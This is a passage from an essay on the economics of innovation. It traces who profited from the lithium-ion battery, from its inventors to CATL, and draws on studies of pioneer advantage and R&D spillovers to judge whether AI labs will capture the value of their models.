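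Historians disagree about who deserves the credit for this. Potter's history on Bored Reading credits Moli and calls the discovery an accident. Lacey (2023), in *A brief history of Li-ion batteries*, credits Dominique Guyomard and Jean-Marie Tarascon, who published in 1993. Moli has the better claim to the discovery itself. Jeff Dahn and two colleagues described the protective effect in a 1990 paper, and Dahn worked at Moli from 1985 to 1990, partly as its research director. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also places the discovery at around the time of the first commercial cells in 1991. Guyomard and Tarascon later developed ethylene carbonate mixtures that worked with high-voltage cathodes. They were then at Bellcore, a laboratory owned jointly by the American regional telephone companies. By the time Dahn's paper appeared, Moli's original investors had lost the company.

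### Asahi Chemical and Sony

Akira Yoshino worked for Asahi Chemical (now Asahi Kasei), a Japanese company whose products included chemicals, fibres and explosives. From 1981 he was developing an anode made of polyacetylene, a plastic that conducts electricity. It worked well, but he had no cathode for it, because the known cathodes contained no lithium and relied on a lithium-metal anode to provide it. At the end of 1982 he read Goodenough's paper, which described a cathode that contained lithium and mentioned that the Oxford group had not found a suitable anode. Early in 1983 he combined his anode with the Oxford cathode in a test tube and made a working battery.

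Polyacetylene was too bulky for small devices, so Yoshino looked for a form of carbon to replace it. Every sample from outside manufacturers failed. The first carbon that worked was an experimental fibre from Asahi's own fibre laboratory, and in 1985 he applied for a patent on a battery with a carbon anode and a cobalt oxide cathode. He tested its safety by dropping a steel weight on it at a mountain test site owned by Asahi's explosives business. A lithium-metal battery had started to burn 20 seconds after the same test, while the new one showed no sign of danger an hour later. Asahi's experience supports Nelson's point about companies with many businesses, since the fibre and the test site came from two unrelated divisions. The fibre was very expensive, however, so Asahi's researchers examined more than 100 other carbons and settled on one made from petroleum coke.

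Asahi was less well placed to sell the battery because its management thought little of the battery market and it had neither a battery factory nor devices to put batteries in. In 1987 it showed its prototype to Sony, under a confidentiality agreement according to Lacey, and the two companies tentatively planned a joint venture. While they were still negotiating, Sony put six teams to work on different lithium chemistries and soon arrived at nearly the same combination of materials as Asahi.

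It is hard to tell how much Sony owed to that demonstration. Eisler dates Sony's work with cobalt oxide to 1985, two years before Asahi showed its prototype, while the history on Bored Reading puts the start of Sony's project during the negotiations. Eisler also describes Sony's early anode as graphite when it was coke, so his account may not be exact enough to settle the question.

Sony had what Teece would call the complementary assets. It entered the battery business in 1975 through a joint venture with the American company Union Carbide that lasted until 1986, according to Murata's *Corporate Info*. It also sold camcorders and portable music players that needed better batteries. Its engineers figured out how to produce the cathode material in bulk and how to heat the coke, and worked with suppliers on the separator and the electrolyte. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991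 and had made more than 100,000 by the end of that year. It made more than a million in 1992.

*Asahi Kasei Struggles with Commercialization*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that the launch took Asahi by surprise and that Asahi gave up developing the battery alone. Its joint venture with Toshiba began selling cells in 1992. The partners eventually dissolved the venture, but Asahi kept its basic patents, according to *Yoshino Akira fixes the basic structure of the lithium-ion battery* on The Shashi, a website about Japanese corporate history. Asahi never left the industry altogether, and in August 2025 it agreed to supply separators for car batteries in North America, according to AutoTechInsight's *Asahi Kasei to supply lithium-ion battery separator to Toyota Tsusho* (2025).

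Sony kept improving its cells, replacing coke with a harder carbon and then with graphite, which raised the energy per kilogram from 80 to 120 and then to 155 watt-hours. Other Japanese manufacturers soon did much the same, partly because anyone could license the key patents. Sanyo had overtaken Sony by 1999, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sanyo Leads Market Share with Nickel-Metal Hydride and Lithium-Ion Battery Success*, and was later sold to Panasonic. Sony also had repeated battery fires and large recalls.

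In the year to March 2016, Sony wrote down the value of its battery business by ¥30.6 billion ($271 million), according to a press report titled *Sony murata battery business sale*. In October 2016 it agreed to sell the business, which had 8,500 employees, to Murata, a Japanese maker of electronic components. Murata's *Notice Regarding Acquisition of Battery Business from Sony Corporation* (2016) lists annual sales of about ¥140 billion, net assets of about ¥30 billion and a price of about ¥17.5 billion. The price was about an eighth of one year's sales and less than 60% of book value.

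A price that low suggests that neither side expected much profit from the business as it stood, but it doesn't show that Sony lost money over the 25 years. The notice gives no operating profit, because Sony reported its batteries together with other products. Sony also sold the camcorders that the new cells made lighter, and any profit from those would not appear in the battery accounts.

### Iron phosphate, Hydro-Québec and A123

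Cobalt is expensive, and a cobalt oxide cathode can release oxygen when it overheats, which feeds a fire. Goodenough moved to the University of Texas at Austin in 1986, and ten years later his group there found a cheaper and safer cathode, lithium iron phosphate. It stores less energy for its weight than cobalt oxide and conducts electricity poorly. Lithium can only travel through it along separate channels, and a single defect may block a channel.

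The French chemist Michel Armand helped solve the conductivity problem by coating the particles with carbon. Much of this work took place in Montreal with support from Hydro-Québec, Quebec's publicly owned electricity company, which also took a licence to the Texas patents. The patents led to years of litigation. The University of Texas accused a visiting researcher from NTT, the Japanese telephone company, of taking the idea back to Japan, and NTT settled in 2008 for $30 million.

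The university and Hydro-Québec also fought a long patent case against A123, settled in 2011. A123 was a start-up founded in 2001 on the research of Yet-Ming Chiang, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Chiang had reported that adding traces of other metals made iron phosphate conduct far better. Armand and others thought a conductive film on the particles explained his result. Either way, A123's cells could deliver a lot of power, and they sold well in power tools.

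In August 2009 the US government awarded A123 a $249 million grant for battery factories in Michigan. The next month the company went public at $13.50 a share, raising about $380 million, and the price passed $20 on the first day. But A123 had built for a boom in electric cars that had not arrived. Fisker, a car start-up and one of its main customers, was also struggling, and in 2012 A123 had to replace faulty battery packs at a cost of more than $50 million. It filed for bankruptcy that October, after drawing about half the grant, and Wanxiang bought most of the business for about $257 million. Investors who bought in the flotation and kept their shares lost everything, though anyone who sold in the first weeks made money.

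Chinese manufacturers, such as CATL and BYD, went on to make almost all the world's iron phosphate batteries. They had access to the technology partly because the Swiss-based consortium that managed the main patents, including Goodenough's, let Chinese companies use them without a fee as long as they sold only within China, according to The Information. This gave the manufacturers about ten years of practice in a large, protected market before the core patents began to expire in 2021.

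### Argonne and Envia

Michael Thackeray was a chemist at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), South Africa's state research organisation. In the early 1980s the CSIR paid for him to work in Goodenough's laboratory at Oxford. He found that lithium could move in and out of manganese oxide with a spinel structure. Manganese is much cheaper than cobalt, and the structure's tunnels run in three directions, which allows fast charging. The mining company Anglo American helped pay for the work, and a South African state corporation owned the patent. But the CSIR had committed its battery programme to a high-temperature sodium battery, and in 1993 it abandoned battery research.

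In January 1994 Thackeray moved to Argonne National Laboratory, which is near Chicago and funded by the US Department of Energy. By 2000 his team had developed a cathode that combined nickel, manganese and cobalt (NMC). The first version stored only slightly more energy than cobalt oxide but needed much less cobalt. Jeff Dahn, by then a professor at Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia with funding from the American company 3M, and Tsutomu Ohzuku in Osaka reported very similar materials at about the same time. Argonne licensed its patents to companies including LG Chem of South Korea and BASF of Germany, and firms based in Asia have made nearly all the cells.

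Envia, a start-up in California, was one of the smaller licensees. In 2012 it announced a cell that stored 400 watt-hours per kilogram, a record for a rechargeable lithium-ion cell, and General Motors planned to use its technology in an electric car. General Motors could not reproduce Envia's results and ended the agreement in 2013. Envia had licensed someone else's breakthrough and failed to turn it into a product.

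### Recent failures

24M, which Chiang also co-founded, tried to make ordinary lithium-ion cells more cheaply. Its cells use fewer materials than conventional ones (MIT News, *Simplifying the production of lithium-ion batteries*). The company failed in 2026. Most of the industry never adopted its method, so today's batteries don't depend on it.

Several European manufacturers have failed too. The Swedish company Northvolt went bankrupt in 2025, and the Norwegian company Morrow did in 2026. Lyten, an American firm, took over Northvolt's business and now wants to acquire Morrow as well (Murray, 2026, *US firm Lyten sets sights on Norway's Morrow Batteries following Northvolt acquisition*). In November 2026 a Stockholm court declared another Swedish company, Polarium, bankrupt. Evertiq's *Swedish battery company Polarium declared bankrupt* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to falling prices under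 Chinese competition and weaker demand from telecom companies.

These European firms were trying to manufacture and sell a technology that others had invented. Their bankruptcies are evidence that companies building on earlier research can also lose money, but they are weak evidence of how inventors fare.

### How many were acquired or dissolved

| Organisation | Contribution | Source of money | Fate | Who sold the result |
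|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon | First rechargeable lithium cell with a layered cathode | Exxon | Closed its battery group in the early 1980s | Nobody, on any scale |
| Oxford University, with Harwell | Cobalt oxide cathode | European Economic Community, US Air Force; Harwell for the patent | Harwell collected royalties | Sony, then other Asian manufacturers |
| CSIR, South Africa | Manganese spinel cathode | South African state, Anglo American | Left battery research in 1993 | Asian manufacturers |
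| Moli Energy | Use of ethylene carbonate with graphite | Teck, other investors, governments | Receivership in 1990; sold for $5 million | Japanese manufacturers |
| Asahi Chemical | Carbon anode with cobalt oxide cathode | Asahi | Gave up making cells; kept its patents and still sells separators | Sony, and Asahi's venture with Toshiba |
| Sony | First mass production | Sony | Sold its battery business to Murata in 2017 | Sony |
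| University of Texas | Iron phosphate cathode | Research funds of a public university | Licensed its patents | Mostly Chinese manufacturers |
| Hydro-Québec | Carbon-coated iron phosphate | A state-owned utility | Licensed its patents | Mostly Chinese manufacturers |
| A123 | High-power iron phosphate cells | Private investors, stock market, US government | Bankrupt in 2012; Wanxiang bought it in 2013 | A123, then Wanxiang |
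| Argonne National Laboratory | NMC cathode | US Department of Energy | Licensed its patents | Mostly Asian manufacturers |
| Envia | Higher-energy NMC cell | Private investors, General Motors, US government | Lost General Motors in 2013 | Nobody |
| 24M | Cheaper way to make cells | Mainly private investors | Failed in 2026 | A few licensees |

Ten organisations made or paid for an important advance, not counting Envia and 24M, whose ideas did not spread. Two, Moli and A123, collapsed and passed to new owners. Five were public bodies or worked mainly with public money: Oxford, the CSIR, the University of Texas, Hydro-Québec and Argonne. The other three, Exxon, Asahi and Sony, were large companies that survived but stopped making lithium-ion cells.

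"Breakthroughs made by firms later acquired or dissolved" is therefore inaccurate. It is true of Moli and A123, and of Sony if one counts the sale of its battery division. But half of the organisations were not firms trying to profit from batteries, although Hydro-Québec and the universities welcomed licence fees.

The proportion depends a little on which organisations are counted. Bell Labs, then the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, received a patent in 1981 that first showed a carbon anode in a lithium battery, according to *History of the lithium-ion battery*. Bell Labs now belongs to Nokia, and in 1997 a defence contractor bought Bellcore, where Guyomard and Tarascon worked. Adding them would bring the count to four out of twelve, but both changed hands for reasons unrelated to batteries.

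A weaker version of the claim is correct. None of the ten is a leading manufacturer of lithium-ion cells today, and most of them never sold a successful one. They dropped out for different reasons. Exxon's and Moli's cells were not safe enough, and A123 built its factories before it had the customers. Asahi had a good design but was slow to market it. Only Sony sold a successful lithium-ion battery for many years before losing its lead to competitors who could use the same science.

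## Who made money from batteries, and how far the comparison with AI holds

Most of the organisations that developed the lithium-ion battery earned little from it, though they made a very large industry possible. Since 1991 the gains have gone to companies that put the cells into products, companies that learned to make them cheaply, and customers.

### Camcorders, phones and cars

The first big market for lithium-ion cells was the handheld camcorder, according to CleanTechnica's *The Nobel Prize, Exxon & The Beginning Of A Battery Revolution* (2019). Phones, laptops and portable music players came later. Sony wanted a lighter battery for its Handycam. According to Battery Technology, when Sony asked Harwell for a licence, the scientists there could not at first work out which patent it meant, because the patent had gone unused for eight years.

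Any device maker could buy these cells. In 2003 Apple's iPod began using cells from Amperex Technology Limited (ATL), a young company with factories in southern China. Interconnected's *Robin Zeng CATL's Prodigious Gambler* reports that Samsung, OPPO and other Apple competitors soon ordered from ATL too. A good battery therefore gave no device maker a lasting lead. Apple earned its profits from design, software and a brand, which rivals could not buy from a supplier. Nokia and BlackBerry phones also ran on lithium-ion cells, but both companies lost their markets.

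Tesla is the best example of an application company that benefited from other people's battery research. Elon Musk, its chief executive, used standard cells from the start and worked on processing them more cheaply and packing them into the car, according to The Information. For cars built in China, Tesla bought iron phosphate cells from CATL, a company that grew out of ATL. Avoiding untested chemistries helped Tesla, because no major battery breakthrough reached the market in the 2010s. In 2020 it became the world's most valuable carmaker. But Fisker, a car start-up that bought A123's cells, went bankrupt a year after A123 did.

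### ATL, CATL and BYD

Robin Zeng was an engineer at a Chinese subsidiary of TDK, a Japanese maker of electronic parts. In 1999 he and two of his bosses left to start ATL. ATL had no technology of its own, so Zeng went to the United States and spent more than half of its starting capital on a licence for a lithium-polymer battery, a thin, flat type that suits small devices.

IMD's *CATL* (2022) and several other accounts name Bell Laboratories as the seller. The seller may instead have been Bellcore, the regional telephone companies' laboratory, whose name is easy to confuse with Bell Labs. IndustryWeek traces a plastic lithium-ion battery to work that Bellcore began in 1990. According to Shepard's *Valence Technology Completes Acquisition of Telcordia Bellcore Battery Rights* (2001), Bellcore's successor had granted 15 licences to battery manufacturers around the world by the time it sold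 this technology to the American company Valence. If one of those licences was ATL's, several competitors had the same design.

The licensed cell swelled after repeated charging and sometimes exploded. Zeng's team tried different chemical mixtures until they found one that could take many charges without swelling. Tyler-Dudley, Ferguson and colleagues (2021) write in *CATL* that Sony and other manufacturers also had a problem with swelling. Whether the fault was particular to the licensed cell or common to the industry, ATL got ahead by fixing it, which turned a laboratory design into a product people could safely carry.

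ATL's founders and early investors received only a small part of what the company was later worth. The investment firm Carlyle led a $30 million investment in ATL, partly because ATL's manufacturing costs were very low. Other manufacturers then entered the market and cut their prices. TDK bought ATL in 2005 for $100 million, twice its net assets (RCR Wireless News, *TDK buys battery manufacturer for $100M*, 2005). By 2012, under TDK's ownership, ATL had nearly half of the world market for polymer lithium-ion cells (Pandaily, *Behind CATL's Rise*).

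CATL began as ATL's car-battery business. The Chinese government had started to subsidise electric vehicles, but ATL was foreign-owned and could not benefit, so Zeng split the business off in 2011. ATL kept a 15% stake and sold it in 2015, before most of CATL's growth. From 2016 the government published a list of approved battery makers that included no foreign companies. Carmakers had to buy batteries from companies on the list for their customers to receive a subsidy, which could cover up to a third of a car's price.

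Protection alone cannot explain CATL's success, because more than 200 other Chinese battery companies competed in the same market. CATL won a contract with BMW in 2012, and its engineers worked through BMW's 800 pages of German documentation with BMW's staff. It also bought stakes in lithium, copper and cobalt mines to secure its materials.

BYD, CATL's main Chinese rival, helped CATL by accident. Wang Chuanfu founded BYD in 1995 and began by taking apart the leading batteries and copying them. The company later moved into cars, and in the mid-2010s Wang decided to keep BYD's batteries for its own vehicles. Carmakers that wanted a reputable Chinese supplier then had little choice but to buy from CATL.

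The government scrapped the approved list in 2019. In the first half of 2020 the South Korean company LG Chem became the world's largest maker of car batteries, and CATL fell to third. BYD had also brought out an iron phosphate battery that stored enough energy for ordinary cars, while CATL had concentrated on cells containing nickel. CATL quickly started making iron phosphate cells too and regained first place.

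### What the cell makers earn

Sina Auto's *全球EV电池市场* (2026) ("The global EV battery market") gives figures from the market researcher SNE Research for the energy capacity, in gigawatt-hours (GWh), of batteries in electric and hybrid cars from January to October 2026.

| Company | Country | Capacity (GWh) | Market share | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATL | China | 438.7 | 38.4% | +23.3% |
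| BYD | China | 178.2 | 15.6% | +12.1% |
| LG Energy Solution | South Korea | 89.1 | 7.8% | +0.9% |
| Panasonic | Japan | 40.1 | 3.5% | +4.3% |
| SK On | South Korea | 31.3 | 2.7% | −16.9% |
| Samsung SDI | South Korea | 16.8 | 1.5% | −32.3% |
| All companies | | 1,142.4 | 100% | +21.4% |

Seven Chinese companies, including CATL and BYD, had 73.6% of the market. Iron phosphate cells, which use the cathode that Goodenough's group found in Texas, made up 57.3% of car-battery capacity in the first eight months of the year, according to *글로벌 EV 배터리 19.7% 성장⋯中 7개사 점유율 73.3%* (황, 2026).

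CATL is a very profitable manufacturer. Its third-quarter report, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), lists revenue of 442 billion yuan and a net profit of 64.5 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, a net margin of about 15%. That nine-month profit equaled 17.6% of shareholders' equity. Morningstar's *CATL's Quarterly Profit Rose, But Margins Remain Under Pressure* (2026) reports that CATL earned $3.18 billion in the third quarter alone, more than 30 times what TDK paid for all of ATL.

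Even CATL's gross margin fell from 25.8% in the third quarter of 2025 to 20.7% a year later, according to 肖 (2026), *宁德时代三季报出炉* ("CATL's third-quarter results are out"). The price of lithium carbonate, a raw material, more than tripled between mid-2025 and June 2026, while battery prices rose more slowly. In September 2026 China also brought back a tax on lithium-ion batteries. Analysts at JPMorgan expect carmakers to pass part of their own rising costs on to battery suppliers, and think smaller suppliers will suffer more than CATL.

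BYD puts many of its cells into its own cars, so much of what it earns on them appears as profit on cars. Falling sales are a bad sign for the weaker companies, because a factory costs nearly as much to own when it is half idle. SK On's and LG's sales in North America both fell by more than 40% in the first ten months of 2026. Goldman Sachs lost its entire $900 million stake in Northvolt.

### What buyers gained

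Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, measured how fast cells became cheaper, because earlier estimates ranged from 9% to 29% a year. They collected 25 series of past prices and costs, adjusted them for inflation, and combined the most reliable into one. They estimated that the price per unit of storage had fallen by about 97% since 1991, and by an average of 13% a year from 1992 to 2016.

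The price fell by about 20% each time the total amount of storage ever sold doubled. At that rate, a 97% fall takes nearly 16 doublings. Cells also came to store more energy for their size. Adjusting for that improvement, Ziegler and Trancik estimate that the price fell 17% a year.

Much of the saving came from better factories. The machines that coat foil with electrode material became almost ten times faster, which cut the equipment cost per cell by roughly 90%, according to Bored Reading. The largest factories' annual output grew from a few tenths of a gigawatt-hour to tens of gigawatt-hours.

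Prices have kept falling since then, though not every year. In 2021 CATL's iron phosphate cells cost about $80 per kilowatt-hour. In August 2026 Chinese cells of the same chemistry, made for grid storage, sold for 0.365 yuan per watt-hour, or about $55 per kilowatt-hour. That was more than 20% higher than at the end of 2025, because material prices rose.

Buyers have received most of the savings from cheaper battery production since 1991. CATL's net margin in the third quarter of 2026 was about 13%, so its customers would pay only about 13% less if it gave up all its profit. A company with no competitors could have kept its prices high and taken the savings as profit.

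It is harder to say how much that is worth in money. Cells that cost $3,000 in 2018 would have cost about $100,000 in 1991, but hardly anyone would have bought an electric car at that price, so the $97,000 difference overstates the driver's gain. Carmakers and phone makers also kept some of the savings instead of passing them on to their customers.

### Where the battery argument goes wrong

Batteries are good evidence that paying for a breakthrough can bring a poor return, but much weaker evidence that application companies then get the profit. Several application companies did very well, above all Apple and Tesla, but so did the component makers CATL, ATL and Sony's battery division. Gene Berdichevsky, whose start-up Sila makes battery materials, told The Information that the contest depended on "who gets to scale".

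A battery cell is more like an AI model than an AI application, because many companies build the same cell or the same model into different products. CATL's counterpart in AI would be a company that makes or runs models more cheaply and reliably than others. It could be a company that started later and works with open-weight models, a cloud company, or one of today's frontier labs. If this comparison holds, a lab should worry more about other model makers than about its own customers.

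BYD, by contrast, started with cells and moved into cars, much as a lab might move from models into applications. But it refused to sell batteries to other carmakers, so they became CATL's customers. A lab that competes with its customers may likewise lose them to a supplier that doesn't.

The history is also easy to misread because the winners are more visible than the losers. Most of CATL's 200 Chinese rivals are far from the top ten, so trying to master production was risky too. The winners also had years of government protection, which people usually leave out when they make the argument about AI.

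### How AI differs from batteries

Nearly twenty years passed between Exxon's first work on the battery in 1972 and Sony's first sales in 1991. An investor who wants 10% a year needs more than six dollars back after 19 years for every dollar spent. Harwell's patent also expired after only about nine years of sales. AI labs can start charging for a model within months of training it, so they avoid the delay that hurt the battery's inventors. This difference weakens the comparison. But rivals can also match a new model within months, so the labs may have very little time to collect their revenue.

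Battery research was cheap compared with production. Investors lost $120 million on Moli, while CATL had assets of 1.18 trillion yuan, about $177 billion, in September 2026. Universities and small companies could not pay for factories on that scale, so companies with more money took over. Frontier labs already buy or rent the expensive equipment, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over their business in the same way.

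A battery factory can make much the same cell for years, while a lab has to pay for another training run each time it wants a better model. CATL spent about 11% of its revenue on research and development in 2017. Anthropic spent more than half of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, although that figure includes the cost of serving customers. This difference makes it more likely that labs will earn poor returns, but it isn't evidence that application companies will earn good ones.

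**Patents and secrets.** Rivals could read about the main battery inventions and usually license them. Manufacturers kept their own know-how secret, including their electrolyte recipes. They also sometimes enforce patents. In 2024, a Munich court found that the Chinese battery maker CosMX and the laptop maker Acer had infringed one of ATL's patents (Schulze 2025, *CosMX and ATL take laptop battery fight to next round*).

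Most frontier labs keep their weights secret, which makes the labs more like CATL than like Oxford. As long as the secrets hold, this weakens the claim that later application companies will gain more than the labs. If the knowledge leaks, a lab could be worse off than Harwell, which at least collected royalties.

The universities, the public laboratories and Exxon never had battery customers to keep, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell directly to millions of people and companies. This is the most important difference, and because of it we can learn little about the AI labs from most of the battery cases.

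Sony is the exception because it had customers and still lost its lead. It supports the claim better than Exxon or Oxford does, but one company is weak evidence, and Sony did not depend on batteries.

**Changing suppliers.** A carmaker designs a vehicle around a particular cell and tests the two together, as BMW did with CATL, so changing suppliers partway through production is slow and expensive. Many companies that use AI can switch to a different model with much less work. CATL therefore has some protection that a lab selling only access to its models may lack. In this respect, the inventor's position looks worse in AI than in batteries, which strengthens the claim that later application companies will gain more than the labs.

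AI models change far faster than batteries. Today's lithium-ion cells still work much as Sony's did in 1991, so manufacturers that started late had decades to learn how to make nearly the same product for less, and what they learned stayed useful. By the time a company learns to copy the best AI model, customers may want a newer one that the original lab already has.

Rapid progress thus protects the leading labs as long as customers will pay more for the newest model, a protection Sony did not have. If progress slowed, or if older models became good enough for most work, low-cost producers would have time to catch up, and AI would become much more like batteries.

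## How often innovators lose out in other industries

EMI and Sony both lost their lead in a product they had pioneered, but two cases show only that this can happen. Once an industry's outcome is known, it is easy to find examples for either side, and DuPont's nylon would suggest that research is very profitable. A better test is to choose many products or firms by a rule that ignores who won, and then find out what happened to each.

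### How long pioneers last

In the 1980s the evidence seemed to favour pioneers, who held about 30% of their markets in several studies. Most of these studies used a database in which managers described their own businesses. The database left out failed companies, and 52% of the companies in it called themselves pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, avoided both problems by reading accounts written while each market was young. In 1965, for example, the magazine *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains", though a reader today would guess that the phrase referred to McDonald's.

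Golder and Tellis used 450 articles and 125 books to identify the first company to sell each of 36 products, including cameras, video recorders and disposable nappies. Seventeen of these pioneers (47%) had since stopped selling the product under their original brand. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting those 17 as zero, and only four still led their markets. In markets that began after the Second World War, pioneers typically led for five years.

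Companies that took the lead while sales were starting to grow did much better. They entered 13 years after the pioneer on average. Only 8% failed, and 53% were still the market leader. Procter & Gamble's Pampers, for example, came 11 years after Chux, the first disposable nappy. Golder and Tellis think these companies succeeded because they saw the opportunity and spent heavily on developing the market.

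Pioneers of durable goods, such as machines, failed 67% of the time, compared with 28% for goods such as food and soap. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods. AI changes faster than any of these products did, so the 67% figure is probably more relevant.

Golder and Tellis point out that their study measures market share, not profit. A pioneer could have earned plenty in its five years as leader and then left. The first seller was not always the inventor. Bell Labs had a working colour television in 1929, but RCA sold the first one in 1954. The results also depend on how each market is defined. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower because 3M was selling copying machines nine years earlier, but *Pioneer Strategies* (2026) notes that Xerox would be the pioneer under a different definition of the market.

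*First In, First Out?* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2004) examined 45 office products and household durables. It found that pioneers survived for less time, on average, if their product became more useful as more people used it, like a telephone, even though this might be expected to protect them. Radical and technology-intensive products were exceptions. AI would probably be an exception too, so the study gives little support to the view that AI's pioneers will lose out.

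### What it costs to copy

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, used figures from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms to measure the cost of legally copying 48 new products. They counted every cost from the copier's first research to the product's launch, such as building a factory or finding a way around a patent. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that, on average, copying cost 65% of what the innovator had spent and took 70% of the time.

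In the hypothetical example of a product that cost 100 to develop, a rival would copy it only if copying cost less than 30, and would have stayed out at a cost of 65. But rivals copied about 60% of the patented products in the study within four years, so many of these markets must have had room for more than one seller.

Patents made less difference than people often assume. For 23 of 33 products, the firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of copying by less than 20%, though for six products patents had at least doubled it. The firms would have launched about half of the patented products without patent protection, and most of the rest were drugs. Outside the drug industry, fewer than a quarter of the patented products depended on patent protection.

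These are the firms' own estimates, and the sample contains only launched products. If fear of copying led companies to abandon other products, the study missed them and understates the harm from copying. It also covers only physical products. Copying software doesn't require a new factory, so the 65% may be too high for AI.

### How much of the gain the innovator keeps

Other firms can learn from a firm's research, but they can also lose customers because of it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects using data on 705 listed US firms. They assumed that firms could learn from each other if they patented in the same fields, and that they competed if they sold in the same industries. To check that research caused these effects, they used changes in tax breaks, which affect the cost of research for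 reasons unrelated to a firm's prospects.

Firms' research helped other firms more than it harmed them. An extra $100 of accumulated research raised total output by about $55 a year, while the firm that paid for it gained about $21. Smaller firms' research benefited others less because they tended to work in technological niches. A frontier lab works in an area that many other firms share, so its research probably benefits others more than the average firm's does.

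Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. The gap had widened:

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + ½ × 0.086) = 13.6%

The 2.345 is a typical firm's annual sales divided by its accumulated research. A 1% increase in a firm's own research raises its output by 0.015%, and a 1% increase in research by firms in the same technical fields raises it by 0.231%. A 1% increase in its competitors' research lowers its market value by 0.086%, and the calculation assumes that half of this fall reflects lost output. The output a firm takes from its competitors counts toward the private return but not the social one, because the competitors lose what the firm gains. It accounts for about $10 of the $13.60 that a firm earns on an extra $100 of research.

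Most of the private return therefore comes from taking business from competitors. The calculation treats all firms as equal in size and in their links to others, which they are not, and the sample includes only publicly traded companies.

In 2004, the Yale economist William Nordhaus made a much smaller estimate, that innovators capture about 2.2% of the total benefit of technological progress. He studied how much of that benefit went into profits and how much reached customers through lower prices in American business from 1948 to 2001. ITIF, an American think tank, quotes his estimate in its article *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*.

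Bloom and his colleagues report figures that imply innovators keep a quarter or more of the gains. But they estimate how an extra dollar of research affects the output of American firms, whereas Nordhaus covers all technological progress, including improvements that nobody paid a laboratory to find, and counts what customers gain. His figure is an average for the whole economy, so we can't use it to predict what any one company will keep.

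The total benefit of innovation is large. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2020) estimated it for the whole economy, so one firm's gain at another's expense cancels out. According to ITIF (2020), their estimates range from four dollars of benefit per dollar spent on innovation to about twenty. These estimates don't show who receives the benefit.

### Why a small share can be enough

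An innovator's return depends on how much it earns compared with what it spent, and its share of the total benefit matters only because it affects those earnings. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a discovery worth $200 billion to the world and keeps Nordhaus's 2.2%, or $4.4 billion. If the money arrives evenly over ten years, the return is about 43% a year. Another company that spends $1 billion on a discovery worth $1.5 billion and keeps half of the benefit loses $250 million.

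An innovator that captures 2.2% of a discovery's value breaks even only if the discovery is worth about 45 times what it cost. In the law-firm example, the lab lost $2 billion on a billion contract reviews a year. With two billion reviews, the same research costs and the same share of the benefit, it would have made $1 billion.

An innovator's successes also have to cover the cost of its failures. Only 13.8% of the drugs that enter clinical trials win approval in the United States, so each success has to pay for about seven attempts. If every attempt cost $1 billion, the company with the $200 billion discovery would have spent about $7 billion to get $4.4 billion back. For an AI lab, the equivalent of a failed drug is a training run whose model is no better than its rivals' and brings in little revenue.

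### How firms respond when rivals use their research

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, tested whether companies do less research when rivals use it. They traced which patents cite the scientific articles that companies publish, treating citations in a company's own patents as use of its own science and citations in competitors' patents as use by rivals.

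In a 2020 working paper, Arora and colleagues studied 3,807 listed American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. Companies published more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it. Use by rivals was also associated with a lower stock-market value. The researchers estimated that a company needed about two citations in its own patents to offset three in its competitors'. In 1990 a company's research was as likely to be cited in its own patents as in rivals', but by 2015 citations by rivals were twice as likely, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021).

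Arora and his colleagues do not claim to have proved cause and effect. They also measure research by the number of published articles, so a company that kept its results secret would appear to have cut its research. Either secrecy or a cut in research would matter for AI, because a lab that publishes less gives its competitors less to use.

Corporate research did pay in the 1920s and 1930s. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, found that American companies that invested in science in those decades obtained more original patents and high stock-market valuations. These were mostly large companies close to the technological frontier, in industries with few competitors. Today's frontier labs are also large and close to the frontier, but they have several strong competitors.

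### Railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines

Narayanan and Kapur base their case for low model prices partly on history. They looked at six industries that, like AI, need enormous investment before they can sell anything, and concluded that in four of them the companies that built the capacity kept little of the value it created.

Railways are the oldest case. Up to 1860, railway capital in the United States returned an estimated 15% a year, counting indirect gains. Later, the companies built too many lines and cut prices to fill them. Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, cites estimates that in 1890 American railways earned their owners 3.5% a year, while the return to society was 48%. More than 100 railway companies became insolvent after the financial panic of 1893, but the tracks stayed in use.

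Catalini gives Standard Oil and the retailer Sears as examples of companies that gained. Sears sold by mail order and delivered by rail, and its sales grew from $750,000 in 1895 to $50 million in 1907. Standard Oil profited because the Pennsylvania Railroad depended on its business. In the 1870s it supplied most of the oil that the railway carried. When a company affiliated with the railway began refining oil, Standard Oil moved its freight to other lines. The Pennsylvania started a price war to replace the lost business but ran short of money after a strike in 1877, and the affiliate's assets went to Standard Oil.

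The electricity industry did so well that governments turned it into a regulated utility, but factories gained more than the power companies did. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and almost 80% three decades later. Over about the same period, annual productivity growth in manufacturing rose from 1.5% to 5.1%.

Telecoms companies laid so much optical fibre in the late 1990s that capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices collapsed, and the companies' stock-market value fell by about $2 trillion. Internet companies later built their businesses on the cheap capacity. Airlines typically keep only 2–4% of revenue as profit, which often does not cover their cost of capital.

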